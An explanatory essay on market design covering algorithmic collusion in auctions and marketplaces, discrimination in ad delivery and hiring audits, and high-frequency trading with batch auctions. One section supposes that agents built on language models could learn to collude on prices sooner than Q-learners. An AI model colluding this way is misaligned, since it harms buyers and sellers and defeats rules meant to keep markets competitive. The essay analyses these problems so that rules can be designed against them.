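The best-supported explanation concerns what happens after one program outbids the other. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns an average of 0.35 per auction. If one tries 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65, while the other earns nothing and starts trying other bids. The winner would only pay more by bidding higher, so the two often meet again at 0.35. Each now earns an average of 0.325, less than the 0.35 they earned at 0.30. Their tables of estimated earnings still contain the old, higher figure for 0.30, so their bids drift back down. In a second-price auction, the program that outbids a competitor at 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it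 bids 0.35 or 0.95. Nothing keeps its bid low, and the competitor has to bid much higher to win again.

Xu and Zhao accept the difference between the formats but dispute the explanation. In their analysis, both formats eventually lead to competitive bids, but first-price auctions take far longer because random experiments with much higher bids keep interrupting the learning. Bids that become competitive only eventually may be of little use to a seller. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran one first-price experiment for 100 million auctions without letting the programs stop experimenting, and the bids stayed low.

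### Telling bidders what would have won

Banchio and Skrzypacz solved the problem in their simulation with a small rule change. After each round of a first-price auction, they gave the bidding programs the competing bid, which the programs used to calculate what every possible bid would have earned. After a winning bid of 0.35, for example, a program could calculate that 0.30 would have earned nothing, so it lowered its estimate for 0.30 and did not drift back to that bid. Bids rose to about 0.90, close to the competitive level. When Google moved its advertising exchange from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019, it similarly began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won.

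Other remedies were less effective. A minimum price of 0.20 ruled out the lowest bids, but the programs still colluded above it. Adding a third bidder made collusion harder, but collusion returned when the programs gave future payoffs more weight.

Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that disclosure could backfire with more sophisticated programs, because bidders with a memory could use the same information to monitor each other, as cartels do. Such bidders could also collude in a second-price auction by taking turns winning. In each round, the bidder whose turn it is bids 0.95 and the other bids 0.05, so the winner pays only 0.05. The other has no reason to interfere, because it would have to pay 0.95 to win. With finely spaced bids, even bidders who care almost nothing about the future can keep this up. In a first-price auction, taking turns requires them to value the next round at least about 62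 percent as much as the present one. Second-price auctions resisted collusion by the simplest learners, but in theory they make collusion easier for bidders who can coordinate. A strategy-proof auction guarantees that honest bidding is best within a single auction, but not across a long series of them.

### What low regret rules out

These results don't contradict the guarantee for bidders with low regret. The table shows the average result per round for two bidders in a first-price auction who each value the item at 1. In the first row, they take turns winning with a bid of 0.20. The second row is close to what Banchio and Skrzypacz found.

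| Behaviour | Each bidder earns | Best fixed bid would have earned | Regret | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns winning at 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 (bid 0.25) | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Both always bid 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.70 (bid 0.30) | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Both always bid 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.025 (bid 0.95) | 0 | 0.95 |

Total welfare is 1 in every row because collusion here only moves money from the seller to the bidders. Regret does differ between rows. A bidder that takes turns could have earned 0.75 by always bidding 0.25 if the other bidder's bids had stayed the same, so its regret is high and the theorem for low-regret learners does not apply to it.

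But the other bidder would probably have changed its bids. A bidder that stopped taking turns would provoke a bidding war and might end up with 0.025 a round instead of 0.40. For a patient operator, high regret can be a sign of success. The auction's rules don't require an operator to choose a low-regret program.

A program with low regret can also serve its operator badly. Suppose a firm's program decides each day whether to enter a market that a larger firm dominates. Entering earns $1 a day when the larger firm's price is high and loses $1 a day when it is low. The larger firm keeps its price low for 1,000 days and then high for 1,000 days. A program that always picks the action with the best total so far will stay out on all 2,000 days, because entering would not recover its early losses until the last day. Its regret is zero, since always entering would also have earned nothing overall.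 Its calibrated regret, a stricter measure, is also zero, because it used only one action throughout. Yet a program that responded to the price rise by entering could have earned almost $1,000. The larger firm has exploited the program's reliance on old results, and its customers have paid the high price for 1,000 days because no competitor entered.

An operator that loses money this way has good reason to switch to a program that reacts faster or plans ahead. The switch may protect the operator, but the guarantee might not cover the new program.

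### Other learners and other aims

The 0.24 result also depends heavily on how the programs learn. Banchio and Skrzypacz had started every estimate at a very high value so that the programs would try many bids before settling. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) reproduced the result in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*. When they instead started the estimates at zero and kept the rate of experimentation constant, the bids rose to the competitive level. Programs that put little weight on the future also bid close to that level.

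Further experiments used Exp3, a standard low-regret method. It chooses bids at random and raises the probability of those that have done well, giving extra credit to successful bids it rarely tries so that they are not overlooked. Two Exp3 programs quickly reached competitive bids. A Q-learning program facing an Exp3 program also learned to bid competitively, but more slowly. Most other combinations gave the same result, though a few simple methods still produced low bids against certain Q-learners. Exp3 programs also learned the equilibrium when each bidder's value changed at random from round to round, a setting closer to real advertising auctions.

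This suggests that collusion in auctions is more fragile than the first experiments implied, especially when competitors use different software. Collusion could still be likely in practice, because operators choose their programs. If two firms found that a pair of settings earned them 15 times as much as competitive bidding (0.375 a round rather than 0.025), they would have a strong reason to keep those settings.

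Bichler and colleagues found another threat to the seller's revenue that requires no collusion. Advertisers often give a fixed budget to a specialised firm and judge it by return on investment, which is profit divided by cost. If each slot is worth $1, such a bidder would rather win one for 25 cents than two for 50 cents each, even though two would bring more profit. Suppose two bidders each value a slot at an amount equally likely to be anything up to $1, and the minimum price is 5 cents. In a first-price auction where both maximise profit, a bidder that values the slot at $1 bids about 50 cents in equilibrium. If both maximise return on investment, that bid falls to 25 cents. In a second-price auction, bidding the slot's true value remains best for both kinds of bidder.

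The simple proof of the efficiency guarantee assumed that bidders maximise profit, so it doesn't apply directly to these bidders. Their low bids also look like collusion to an outsider. Some advertising exchanges reported large revenue losses after switching to first-price auctions, and Bichler and colleagues think the bidders' aims may explain this better than collusion. The exchanges switched at different times, while the economy and advertising demand were also changing, so it is hard to tell from their records which explanation is right.

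### Rules that reward price cuts

Online marketplaces can influence prices by choosing which sellers to show. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) tested two rules for doing this on Q-learning sellers, in a market almost identical to the one Calvano and colleagues used. The simpler rule shows shoppers only the cheapest products. If sellers compete, this should push prices down to cost. If they collude, theory predicts prices will fall too little to make up for shoppers having fewer products to choose from.

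In simulations with two sellers that put a lot of weight on future profits, the simple rule of showing every shopper only the cheaper product worked much better when the products were close substitutes. Prices then fell by about 8 percent, and consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, rose by 35 percent. When the products differed more, prices fell by about 7 percent, but shoppers were about 7 percent worse off because many of them would have preferred the product they could not see. Sellers that put less weight on the future behaved more like competitors, and the rule then often helped shoppers even when the products differed more.

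The second rule rewards a price cut for longer, which undermines collusion. The seller with the lowest price wins the display slot and keeps it in later periods unless it raises its price or a competitor undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose two sellers split a monopoly profit of $100 a day equally. If one cuts its price slightly, it takes the slot and nearly the whole $100. The other would normally punish it by undercutting, but now has to undercut by more than the margin. The first seller can lower its price until no competitor could afford to undercut it by that much. If it still earns more than $50 a day at this price, cheating pays better than colluding, however patient the sellers are.

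The learning sellers responded strongly. The table shows the best results for two sellers, compared with no rule.

| Products | Rule | Change in price | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes | Lasting reward | −15% | +75% |
| More distinct | Lasting reward | −18% | +25% |
| More distinct | Lasting reward, sellers' programs track who holds the slot | not given | +50% |

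For the more distinct products, Johnson and colleagues also varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. When 70 percent of shoppers saw a single product, the lasting reward benefited shoppers in 68 percent of the settings, and the simple rule did so in 13 percent. With three sellers, the figures were 98 percent and zero.

The rule's details mattered in ways the theory had not predicted. Shoppers gained most from the lasting reward when a few of them could still see every product. When the rule applied to all shoppers, the gains dropped sharply, probably because a seller without the slot then earned nothing across a wide range of prices and could not learn which were better. Too large a margin caused a similar problem, although in theory it should have done no harm. A designer who checked only the equilibrium would have missed that a rule for learning programs has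 to give them useful feedback as well as the right incentive.

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) conclude that protecting shoppers may require rules that take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally. The drawback is that a new seller with a slightly lower price may stay hidden. In *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023), they propose cancelling the favoured seller's advantage at random from time to time, which in theory can still bring prices down to cost.

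The marketplace also needs an incentive to favor lower prices. If it takes a percentage of sales and its sellers' costs are close to zero, either rule can reduce its income. In the simulations with more distinct products, the lasting reward would have reduced the marketplace's revenue unless each 1 percent gain in consumer surplus attracted about 2 percent more shoppers.

### Agents built on language models

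Operators can now let a language model set prices. Its training already covers a good deal about markets, so it does not need 850,000 periods to learn about price wars. If such models do collude, they could start much sooner than Q-learners, and the objection that collusion takes too long to learn would not apply to them.

Economic knowledge may also be a less reliable remedy for these agents. A Q-learner built to assume that demand falls as prices rise can find the competitive price sooner, but an agent that also has information about why firms avoid price wars may keep its price above that level.

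Competitors that use different models may find it harder to collude, as Q-learners did when they faced Exp3. But two language models trained on much the same text could have more in common than Q-learning and Exp3 do, and many firms may buy the same model. A designer therefore has to test a rule on groups of identical agents and on mixed groups, using instructions that ordinary businesses would write.

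### Testing market rules on deployed agents

Simulations can show that a rule fails against some learning algorithm, but only a trial in a real market can show which algorithms operators will use. An advertising exchange could randomly assign groups of slots to second-price auctions, first-price auctions that reveal the winning bid, and first-price auctions that do not. The groups would have to be large, such as all the slots in one country, because a program may use what it learns in one auction when it bids in another.

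If revenue were low only where the exchange kept the winning bid secret, Banchio and Skrzypacz's explanation would gain a lot of support. If it were low in both kinds of first-price auction, the bidders' focus on return on investment would be a more likely cause. Some advertisers might also agree to reveal how much they value a slot, which would let researchers calculate their programs' regret and check whether the efficiency guarantee applies to them.

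To distinguish collusion from poor learning, researchers could repeat the test that Calvano and colleagues used. They could briefly raise a volunteer's bids and watch its competitors. If the competitors bid aggressively for a while and then returned to their old bids, this would suggest that they had learned to punish deviations. If they did not react and the volunteer earned more, its program had probably failed to learn a more profitable bid.

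A marketplace could test the lasting reward in the same way by applying it to randomly chosen product categories, then measuring prices, the range of products people buy and how many new sellers survive. The trial should run long enough for operators to replace their software, because a rule that is effective against their current software may fail once they choose new software to suit the rule.

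## Whether discrimination can be prevented by rules or only found by audit

The market rules discussed so far mainly protect buyers and sellers. Discrimination often harms people who are neither, such as a woman who never sees a job advertisement because another company paid more to reach her, or an applicant whom a screening program rejects.

### How a neutral advertisement reaches fewer women

Social media platforms auction each chance to show someone an advertisement, called an impression. Suppose an employer bids 1 cent for every impression. Clothing and cosmetics companies also want to reach women, so the highest competing bid is equally likely to be any amount up to 2 cents for a woman, but only up to 1.25 cents for a man. The employer wins half of the auctions for women and 80 percent of those for men. If the platform has as many women as men, about 62 percent of the employer's impressions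 go to men, although no bidder wanted to keep women from seeing the job. The result is efficient by the usual measure, because each impression goes to whoever will pay the most for it.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found this pattern in a field test. They ran an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 190 countries and set it to reach men and women alike, but it reached over 20 percent more men than women. Price explains the gap better than a lack of interest among women, who were at least as likely as men to click on the advertisement when they saw it. Many advertisers compete for young women, and those aged 25 to 34 were especially expensive to reach, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute. The paper's journal version reports the same pattern on other major platforms.

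Price explains only part of the skew in who sees an advertisement. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought advertisements on Facebook and varied the budget or the content while keeping the target audience the same. With very low budgets the actual audience was more than 55 percent male, and with high budgets it was more than 55 percent female, as one would expect if women cost more to reach. Content had a larger effect. The audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for taxi jobs.

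The researchers also made some images almost completely transparent, so that a person saw a blank space but a program could still read the picture. Delivery was still skewed. Since viewers had nothing to react to, Facebook's software must have predicted from the picture who would be interested. Nobody could have discovered this from the advertisers' choices, which were neutral. Outsiders had to run experiments, much like the paired tests used to study landlords.

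### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, under the Fair Housing Act, and a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, according to the department's summary of the case. That sum is trivial for Meta, so the settlement's value depended on its other main term, a new system to correct skewed delivery of housing advertisements.

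*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an advertisement with its eligible audience. This audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For each group, the system takes the absolute difference between the group's share of the advertisement's impressions and its share of all impressions shown to the eligible audience. The variance is half the sum of these differences. If men and women each account for 50 percent of all impressions shown to the eligible audience, but women get 60 percent of the advertisement's impressions, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 percent. This is the share of the advertisement's impressions that would have to move from women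 to men to restore the balance.

The system makes its corrections through the auction, in which Meta ranks competing advertisements by

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score.

Suppose an advertiser bids $2, the quality score is 0.01, and Meta expects 3 percent of men and 2 percent of women to respond. The total value is 0.07 for a man and 0.05 for a woman, so the advertisement wins more auctions for men. If Meta multiplies the bid by 1.5 for women, the values are equal. In practice, the system uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance to predict whether raising or lowering the bid would reduce the imbalance. It doesn't receive the viewer's race or gender, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the result is the same as using them directly.

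The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023. The table shows the share of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions that had to stay within each limit, according to a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) to the court. The targets for advertisements with fewer impressions were slightly lower.

| Measure | Variance limit | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 |
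|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance as an outside reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the firm, as polluting plants in Gujarat had done with their auditors, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. For its first report, Guidehouse ran synthetic data through Meta's calculations. For a later one, it also assessed how Meta sampled the eligible audience. Guidehouse verified in both reports that Meta had complied. But it had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no test advertisements and learned nothing about costs, so it could check Meta's calculations much better than the figures Meta supplied.

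### What outside tests of the system found

Imana and colleagues ran the tests that Guidehouse did not. In each of 36 comparisons, they ran the same advertisement twice, with a $20 budget for each copy, and labelled only one copy as housing so that Meta would apply the correction. They used advertisements for products such as golf and hair care, because running a real housing advertisement without the label would have broken Meta's rules. Without the correction, the variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 comparisons that measured it. With the correction, it was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Gender was already fairly balanced, so there was less to correct.

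These figures probably make the system look somewhat better than it is. Outsiders can't see the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the results of the corrected advertisements. These advertisements tend to be close to their own average, even if that average differs from the true shares.

The findings on cost don't depend on this estimate. The corrected advertisements reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12 percent more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-care advertisement, both groups saw it less. The settlement limited the imbalance between groups but did not require Meta to maintain the total audience. Meta passed the cost to advertisers, who could not see the adjustments to their bids.

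The targets had other gaps. They counted impressions, not people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also weighted every advertisement above the minimum size equally, so a platform could meet the 81 percent target for race by correcting the smaller advertisements and leaving the largest 19 percent alone. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all impressions. Imana and colleagues showed that the settlement would have allowed Meta to leave the largest advertisements uncorrected, not that Meta had done so.

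Meta had voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, which had no binding targets. The researchers tested this extension by showing the hair-care advertisement to three audiences. Without the correction, 60 to 65 percent of the impressions went to Black users. Labelling the advertisement as housing reduced this share to 43 or 44 percent, but labelling it as a job or credit advertisement left it at 55 to 60 percent. One advertisement is weak evidence, but it suggests that the binding targets made the correction stronger.

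The settlement was scheduled to end on 27 June 2026. *Into the Unknown* (2026), published the month before, still described the system as operating. The targets and the reviewer's checks lasted only as long as the settlement, so Meta could weaken the correction afterward without breaching it. The Fair Housing Act would still apply, but someone would have to find the skew again. Repeating all 36 comparisons would cost only about $1,440 in advertising.

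### Reserving money for each group

A platform can also divide an advertising budget between men and women in advance. Suppose a thousand impressions cost $5 for men and $8 for women. A program that spends $20 on the cheapest impressions buys 4,000, all for men. If the platform reserves $10 for each group, it buys 2,000 impressions for men and 1,250 for women. To buy equal numbers, it would have to spend about $7.70 on men and $12.30 on women, for roughly 1,540 impressions each.

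Imana and colleagues compared a single $20 campaign under Meta's system with four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in each group, and at a lower cost per person. Meta's system was therefore an unnecessarily expensive way to meet the settlement's aim, at least for small advertisements like these.

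This is closer to institutional design than Meta's correction is, because separate budgets for men and women remove the program's incentive to neglect the group that is more expensive to reach. But American advertisers can't use it for housing, jobs or credit, because the platforms forbid them to target these ads by demographic group. The ban that stops an employer from excluding women also stops it from setting aside money to reach them. Meta could split budgets on advertisers' behalf, but it would have to estimate users' race, as it already does from surnames and postcodes to measure variance. Splitting budgets therefore still requires the data an auditor would need, and somebody still has to check the results.

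Another reform would give users some influence over the ad auction. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends asking them which economic opportunities they want to hear about, instead of relying on the platform's guesses. A woman could then say that she is interested in lumber work. This would help when the platform wrongly predicts her interests, but it would not lower the price of showing her the ad.

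### New York City's audit law

New York City chose audits for hiring algorithms. Its Local Law 144 took effect in 2023, and *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the main duties. An employer that uses a covered program for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates in the city that it uses the program, which characteristics the program assesses, and how to request an alternative. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day.

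The central test is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a program selects 200 of 500 men and 90 of 300 women, the rates are 40 and 30 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For a program that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue using the program, although this may expose it to a lawsuit under other laws.

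Auditors must also compare combinations of sex and race, because checking each separately can miss a disparity. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, white women, Black men and white men apply, and a program selects 20, 40, 40 and 20 percent of them respectively. The selection rate is 30 percent for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, so the ratios for sex and race separately are all 1. But the ratio for Black women is 0.5, since their selection rate is half the highest group's 40 percent.

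The required tests leave out age and disability. They also cover only people who applied, so the impact ratio can stay the same even if a skewed advertisement halves the number of women who hear about a job. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can exclude certain periods from the data if it discloses this.

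### Few audits and little enforcement

Few employers have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, students spent up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites for them. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of the employers had open jobs in the city, and the students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices among those 267. Most of the audits showed ratios above 0.8, but employers with bad results had good reason to keep them off their websites. A wider search by Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 reports by early November 2024, covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a report.

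An outsider who finds no report on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or decided that it didn't apply. The law covers a program only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human judgment. An employer can decide that its managers have a larger role than the program and publish nothing.

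Employers had little reason to fear the city's enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the first two years and called the enforcement "ineffective". Three-quarters of test calls to the city's complaints line about hiring programs never reached the responsible department. In 32 published audits, the department found one problem and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted on the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the department also had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

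Suppose an audit costs $50,000 a year, and the maximum fine for a single violation that continues all year is $547,500. An employer then has a financial reason to skip the audit unless it thinks its chance of being fined is more than about 9 percent. If the city waits for complaints that never arrive, employers will probably think the chance is lower than that.

The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and adopt written procedures, and to question employers and ask for demonstrations of their programs where appropriate. These changes should help it find employers that ignore the law, but they do not narrow the exemption for employers whose managers have the larger role.

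Even weak enforcement had some effect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because managers who read résumés may be just as biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

### Making employers and vendors pay

Liability changes what a biased program costs its operator. Suppose an employer's program wrongly rejects 50 women a year, each of whom loses $20,000, and fixing it would cost $100,000. The harm is $1 million a year, so the program is worth fixing. But if only one woman in a hundred sues and wins, the employer expects to pay $10,000 a year and has no financial reason to fix it. If the women can sue together and have a 20 percent chance of winning, the expected cost rises to $200,000, and fixing the program saves the employer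 money, without a regulator having to specify how to fix it.

Federal law already makes American employers liable for selection methods that disadvantage a protected group without a business justification. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits. New York State legislators have proposed bills that would let applicants sue employers, the developers of hiring programs and the vendors that sell them. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the bills would also cover programs that do not play the main part in a decision, which New York City's law leaves out.

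Vendor liability matters because one program may serve thousands of employers, most of which can neither inspect nor change it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant who said he had been rejected for more than 100 jobs sued the company whose software the employers used. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 or over join an age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates. An audit under Local Law 144 would have missed any such discrimination, since the law doesn't cover age.

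A serious weakness of liability is that rejected applicants seldom know why they were rejected, or even that a program was involved. Once a case is under way, a court can order a company to hand over data, but the applicant needs some evidence to get that far, which published audits could supply.

The fear of lawsuits may also make companies test less or keep the results private. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged" review of their audits, which they can generally withhold from opponents in court. California's rules, in force since October 2025, instead encourage testing by allowing courts to consider whether an employer tested for bias and what it did about the results. This gives employers that looked for problems and fixed them a stronger defense than those that avoided looking.

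### Scoring rules that applicants can study

A rule for hiring programs also has to account for how applicants respond to it. Local Law 144 requires employers to tell candidates which characteristics a program assesses, and candidates can adapt to that information. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In the standard model, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues set out in 2016, the institution first publishes a scoring rule. Applicants then change their characteristics if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the effort and expense of changing. The institution has to choose a rule that gives accurate results after applicants have adapted.

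Suppose an employer wants applicants whose true skill merits a score of at least 60 on a test, and a job offer is worth $10,000 to each applicant. Coaching that teaches only test technique costs $1,000 per extra point, so an applicant will pay for up to ten extra points.

- If the employer sets the cut-off at 60, everyone with a true skill of 50 or more gets in.
- If it sets the cut-off at 70, only applicants with a true skill of 60 or more can afford to reach it. The employer now selects exactly the people it wants, but those with skills between 60 and 70 have to pay for useless coaching.

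The more accurate rule thus puts honest applicants at a disadvantage, much as Boston's old school procedure did honest parents. It can also discriminate. Suppose applicants from a poorer group have to travel for coaching and pay $2,000 a point, so they will buy at most five points. A cut-off of 70 then rejects qualified applicants from this group with skills between 60 and 65. Lowering it to 65 admits them, but also admits unqualified applicants from the richer group with skills between 55 and 60. No single cut-off is right for both groups, and American law forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex.

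A better design changes which kind of effort raises an applicant's score most. Suppose an employer adds points for résumé keywords to points for a work sample. An hour spent on keywords earns four points. An hour of real practice earns two points on the work sample and one on keywords, so applicants will polish their keywords. If the employer doubles the weight of the work sample, an hour of practice earns five points and an hour on keywords still earns four, so applicants do best by becoming better at the job.

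This is the nearest thing in hiring to a strategy-proof auction, but it depends on facts the employer has to measure, such as how much practice improves the work sample and whether some groups have less time to practice. An audit based on last year's applicants may also be out of date once this year's have studied the rule. The design makes cheating less attractive to applicants, but it gives the employer no reason to treat them fairly unless it is combined with liability or some other penalty for discrimination.

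### Comparing audit duties with liability

Nobody has yet shown whether audit duties or liability reduces discrimination more. Researchers could find out by sending matched applications to employers in places with different laws. A large study of this kind is feasible, since Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to large American companies. They reported in 2022 that employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about 2 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names.

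Suppose that where employers only have to publish audits, they contact 25 percent of white applicants and 23 percent of equally qualified Black applicants, and that where applicants can sue, they contact 25 percent of both. To detect this difference between the two gaps, researchers would need about 14,500 applications from each group under each law, or 58,000 in all, based on an extension of the earlier sample-size formula. If letting applicants sue only halved the gap, they would need about four times as many.

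States with different laws also differ in other ways, so a comparison within one state would be more convincing. A legislature could phase in the right to sue by company size, which would let researchers compare employers just above and just below the threshold. It could also choose at random which employers have to publish audits first. If the gap narrowed only among employers that could be sued and also had to publish audits, that would suggest that lawsuits depend on evidence from audits.

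The researchers would also need real applicants' records, because matched applications miss disparities that come from traits other than the name. They should count how many people in each group saw the advertisement, how many applied, and how many got the job. Otherwise an employer whose advertisements kept most women from applying could still appear to treat its applicants equally.

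## Whether those who own a market will change its rules: stock exchanges and high-speed trading

A better market rule does little good unless whoever runs the market adopts it. Stock exchanges write most of their own trading rules, and part of their income depends on a feature that some economists have wanted to remove for more than a decade. Chawla and colleagues used high-speed trading as their main example of conduct that regulators should design around instead of policing. There is unusually good evidence both of the harm it does and of why that harm continues.

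### How a stale price earns a profit

Most stock exchanges run a continuous limit order book. Traders can send an order at any moment, and the exchange's computer processes orders one at a time. Orders that cannot trade yet wait in the book, ranked by best price and then by earliest arrival. Firms called market makers keep both a buying price and a slightly higher selling price in the book. They earn the difference, known as the spread, from investors who want to trade immediately.

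Suppose a share is worth $10.00 and ten equally fast firms follow it. One of them acts as market maker, offering to buy at $9.99 and sell at $10.01. The price of a related futures contract then jumps, and all ten firms' programs calculate at the same instant that the share is now worth $10.10. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at $10.01, while the other nine send orders to buy at that price. Nine times out of ten, a buy order arrives before the cancellation, and the market maker then loses 9 cents a share. Profiting from a stale price in the fraction of a second before the market maker can withdraw it is called latency arbitrage.

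Investors end up paying for it. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, gives a formula for the spread that market makers need to charge. If every jump in value has the same size J, and n investors trade between one jump and the next, the formula reduces to

n × h = J − h

where h is half the spread. With nine investors and jumps of 10 cents, h is 1 cent, as in the example. The market maker earns 9 cents from investors between jumps and loses an average of 8.1 cents at each jump (9 cents, nine times out of ten), which leaves 0.9 cents. Each of the other firms has a one in ten chance of gaining 9 cents, so it also averages 0.9 cents. If h were any lower, the market maker would do better to give up and join the snipers. The model leaves out every other cost of market making, so without latency arbitrage its spread would be zero.

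A firm that is slightly faster than the others can win far more than its share of these races, so all of them spend money on speed. In 2010 Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but faster links soon made it obsolete. Each firm has to keep up or lose money on its own stale prices, and once all of them have spent the money, none is ahead. The price of anarchy, as used earlier for auctions, would not include this waste because it excludes what bidders spend before they bid.

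### Why inspecting the programs would find no breach

An auditor who could read all ten programs would find nothing to punish. Each program uses public information, sends orders meant to be filled, and trades at the displayed price. The same firm may be a market maker in one share and a sniper in another. A ban on reacting quickly to public news would also cover the market maker's attempt to cancel its quote and the ordinary trading that keeps the prices of related assets in line.

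Slowing a single firm would not help either, since the other nine would still race. Even if regulators could force all ten to use identical equipment, one message would still arrive first. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim therefore blame the market's design. The exchange treats time as continuous and processes orders one by one, so even a tiny lead is worth money.

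### How a batch auction works

Their remedy is the frequent batch auction, which collects orders over a short interval and clears them together at one price. An exchange might hold one every tenth of a second:

1. During the interval, traders send, change or cancel orders, which the exchange keeps secret.
2. When the interval ends, the exchange ranks the buying orders from the highest price down and the selling orders from the lowest price up, and finds the price at which supply meets demand.
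3. Everyone who trades does so at that price. If buyers want more shares at that price than sellers offer, the exchange divides the shares in proportion to the size of the orders, not by time of arrival within the interval.
4. The exchange publishes the price, the quantity and the unfilled orders, and the next interval begins.

In the earlier example, the market maker now has until the end of the interval to withdraw its offer at $10.01. Suppose another firm is 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster. Its speed matters only if the news arrives when the faster firm still has time to react but the market maker does not. That window lasts 10 microseconds, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval if the interval lasts a tenth of a second.

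Even if the market maker misses the deadline, it loses little. Nine firms want shares worth $10.10, and because the exchange does not favor whichever asked first, they now have to compete on price instead of speed. Their bids push the price up to about $10.10, and the market maker receives that price even though it had offered to sell for less.

With batching, a trader has to wait for the auction and may not get all the shares it asked for. Aldridge (2026), in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, builds a model in which these two drawbacks make batch auctions worse overall than continuous trading, under certain conditions on how often traders arrive and how much their valuations differ. But the loss from waiting in this model is proportional to the time between auctions. With auctions every tenth of a second, the average wait is a twentieth of a second, which few investors would notice.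 Uncertainty about whether an order will be filled completely is a more serious objection, especially for a firm that needs to buy one asset at the same moment it sells another.

### Measuring the races

For years nobody could tell how much latency arbitrage cost, because ordinary market data record only changes to the order book. They leave out messages that arrive too late to change it, so researchers could see the winner's trade but not whether anyone else had raced for it.

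Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using a British legal power to obtain the London Stock Exchange's messages. The data covered the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015 and included failed attempts to buy at a stale price or to cancel one. The researchers counted a race when several traders tried for the same price at almost the same moment and some failed.

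Among the 100 largest companies, the average share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message had arrived slightly earlier, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put the winner's first. Races made up 22 percent of trading volume, and 44 percent when the researchers allowed up to three milliseconds between messages. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. They accepted another trader's posted price in about 80 percent of the trading in these races, but posted the price in only 42 percent, so much of the money came from slower firms.

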